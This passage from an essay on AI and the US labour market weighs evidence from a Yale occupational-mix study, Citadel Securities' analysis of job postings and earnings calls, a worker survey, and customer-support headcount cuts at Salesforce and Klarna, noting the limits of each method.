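The Budget Lab at Yale, a university research centre that sells no AI products, asked more broadly whether Americans are changing occupations unusually fast. It measured changes in the occupational mix. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 per cent of all workers while nurses rose from 5 to 7 per cent, the mix would have changed by two percentage points. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written by members of the team, described broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) added that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but had begun to do so before AI was in wide use. The team also found no clear relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment.

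This design would show a mass movement out of clerical work. It would miss much smaller changes, such as the displacement of half a million people, about 0.3 per cent of American workers. It would also miss losses spread evenly across occupations, and a shift from younger to older workers within the same occupation. The 33 months studied ended in the summer of 2025, before companies had most of the agents that make the bear case plausible.

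### Job advertisements and earnings calls

Job postings respond faster than payrolls. In April 2026, *The Economics of Intelligence*, a note for Citadel Securities (Flight, 2026), tracked postings on the jobs site Indeed. Since May 2025, postings had risen by 18 per cent each for software and accountancy, and by 9 per cent each for customer service and for banking and finance. Postings overall had fallen by 4 per cent, and legal postings had fallen in line with the total.

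One objection was that companies might be hiring software engineers to install the AI that would later replace everyone else. Flight answered by pointing to the other occupations, since companies would not need extra customer service staff to install software. This reply is fair, and these figures are the best evidence against the view that mass replacement had begun by the spring.

However, the starting date makes these figures look better, because Flight measured from the point at which software postings began to rise, near a low. If postings had halved before then, a rise of 18 per cent would still leave them 41 per cent below their old level. More postings also don't necessarily mean more hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more vacancies that they have less intention of filling. The total also counts a posting for a senior accountant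 the same as one for a trainee, so it can rise even when the market for beginners is poor.

Flight's other source was the quarterly conference calls in which executives of large companies discuss results with investors. His team used software to search 9,646 transcripts from S&P 500 companies for key words and classify how each speaker described AI's effect on the workforce. The share of calls that mentioned AI rose from 20 to 64 per cent. Executives presented AI as a complement to workers in 43 per cent of cases, as neutral in 51 per cent, and as a substitute in 5 per cent. Flight emphasised the ratio of complement to substitute, which is roughly eight to one.

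The method detects what executives say in public, where they have reasons to be tactful because employees, customers and politicians can hear them. The "complement" label can also include companies that have cut staff. The imaginary insurer could truthfully tell investors that AI makes its 38 remaining handlers far more productive, and a classifier would count that as a complement even though 62 handlers had left. The transcripts also stop at the end of 2025, before Dorsey showed that investors might welcome hearing that AI replaces workers.

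Mentions of layoffs and hiring freezes fell from a peak of 21 per cent of calls in early 2023 to 13 per cent in late 2025, but mentions of hiring and talent also fell, from 42 to 35 per cent. Flight read these declines as stability. They also match the payroll data, in which employers dismiss and hire fewer people.

He supported his reading with evidence from seven industries that had gone through a technological upheaval in the past 50 years or so. On average, their employment rose relative to the rest of the economy while companies adopted the new technology. But an average of seven cases is little guide to the worst of them, and an industry can gain jobs for decades before it loses them, as Bessen's mills and steelworks did.

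Citadel Securities had a position to defend, having attacked the Citrini memo in February, and Flight noted that the results matched what his team already believed. The firm also makes its money from trading, and it designed the classification itself. Another team sorting the same transcripts might separate "neutral" from "substitute" differently, though none of this makes the count wrong.

### Jobs that never existed

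Asking workers directly avoids some of these problems. In the summer of 2026, YouGov polled 1,250 American workers for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Around 6 per cent had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion.

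Three per cent of 1,250 is about 38 people, so the true figure could easily be 2 or 4 per cent. If 3 per cent held for all of America's roughly 160 million workers, it would mean nearly 5 million lost jobs in three and a half years. But people often don't know why an employer let them go, so some will blame AI for a cut that had other causes, and others will believe it was restructuring when AI was the real reason.

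Surveys of this kind cannot identify the people a company would otherwise have hired. If the insurer fills none of the 15 vacancies that open up each year, 15 people work elsewhere or keep looking. None of them has lost a job, and most will never know the vacancy existed. Researchers can only estimate such losses by comparing occupations exposed to AI with others, and any other difference between those occupations could also explain the result.

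Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead, because adoption isn't random. A company may buy AI because it is growing, which makes AI look good for employment, or because it is struggling and needs to cut costs, which makes AI look bad. Companies may also stop hiring before they adopt anything, because they expect better models next year. The most convincing study would introduce AI in randomly chosen departments of the same company and track headcount and output for several years, but few managers would agree to that.

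### Where the pattern appears

Salesforce's customer support is the closest match to what the bear case predicts. By the company's account, its support staff fell by 44 per cent while customers got about the same service. Klarna's support looks similar, although the people affected mostly worked for other companies. Neither company's support is close to running without people. Salesforce kept about 5,000 support staff, or 56 per cent, while the imaginary insurer keeps 38 per cent of its handlers.

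Customer support is also unusually well suited to automation. Conversations are short and take place in text or speech, companies already record whether customers were satisfied, and an unhappy customer can ask for a person. Lower headcount in support is therefore weak evidence that AI can replace workers in functions where mistakes go unnoticed for months.

At the level of whole occupations, the pattern has not appeared across workers of all ages. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but payroll records do not measure output, so they cannot show whether AI or older colleagues have taken over the work, or whether it is going undone. The economy as a whole shows no sign of the pattern, which is unsurprising given that monthly AI spending per employee at the median firm in Ramp's data had risen by less than $10.

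Labour data could miss much of AI's effect on office jobs because payrolls shrink some time after a capable model appears. The payroll study ends in June 2026. OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents finish two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October of that year, so nearly all the labour data reflect weaker models than those now on sale. An insurer convinced by the autumn models might sign a contract in early 2027, spend a year on integration and run the agent alongside its handlers for six months. During that time it would employ more people than before, counting the engineers. Its headcount would start to fall in the second half of 2028.

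Supporters of the bear case can always blame a lack of evidence on companies being slow to integrate AI, so they should name a date by which the evidence should appear. Customer support is the fairest test, because companies have had AI agents that could do much of the work since at least 2025. If support employment, including at contractors, has not fallen substantially by the end of 2028 while the number of enquiries has held up, slow integration will no longer be a good explanation.
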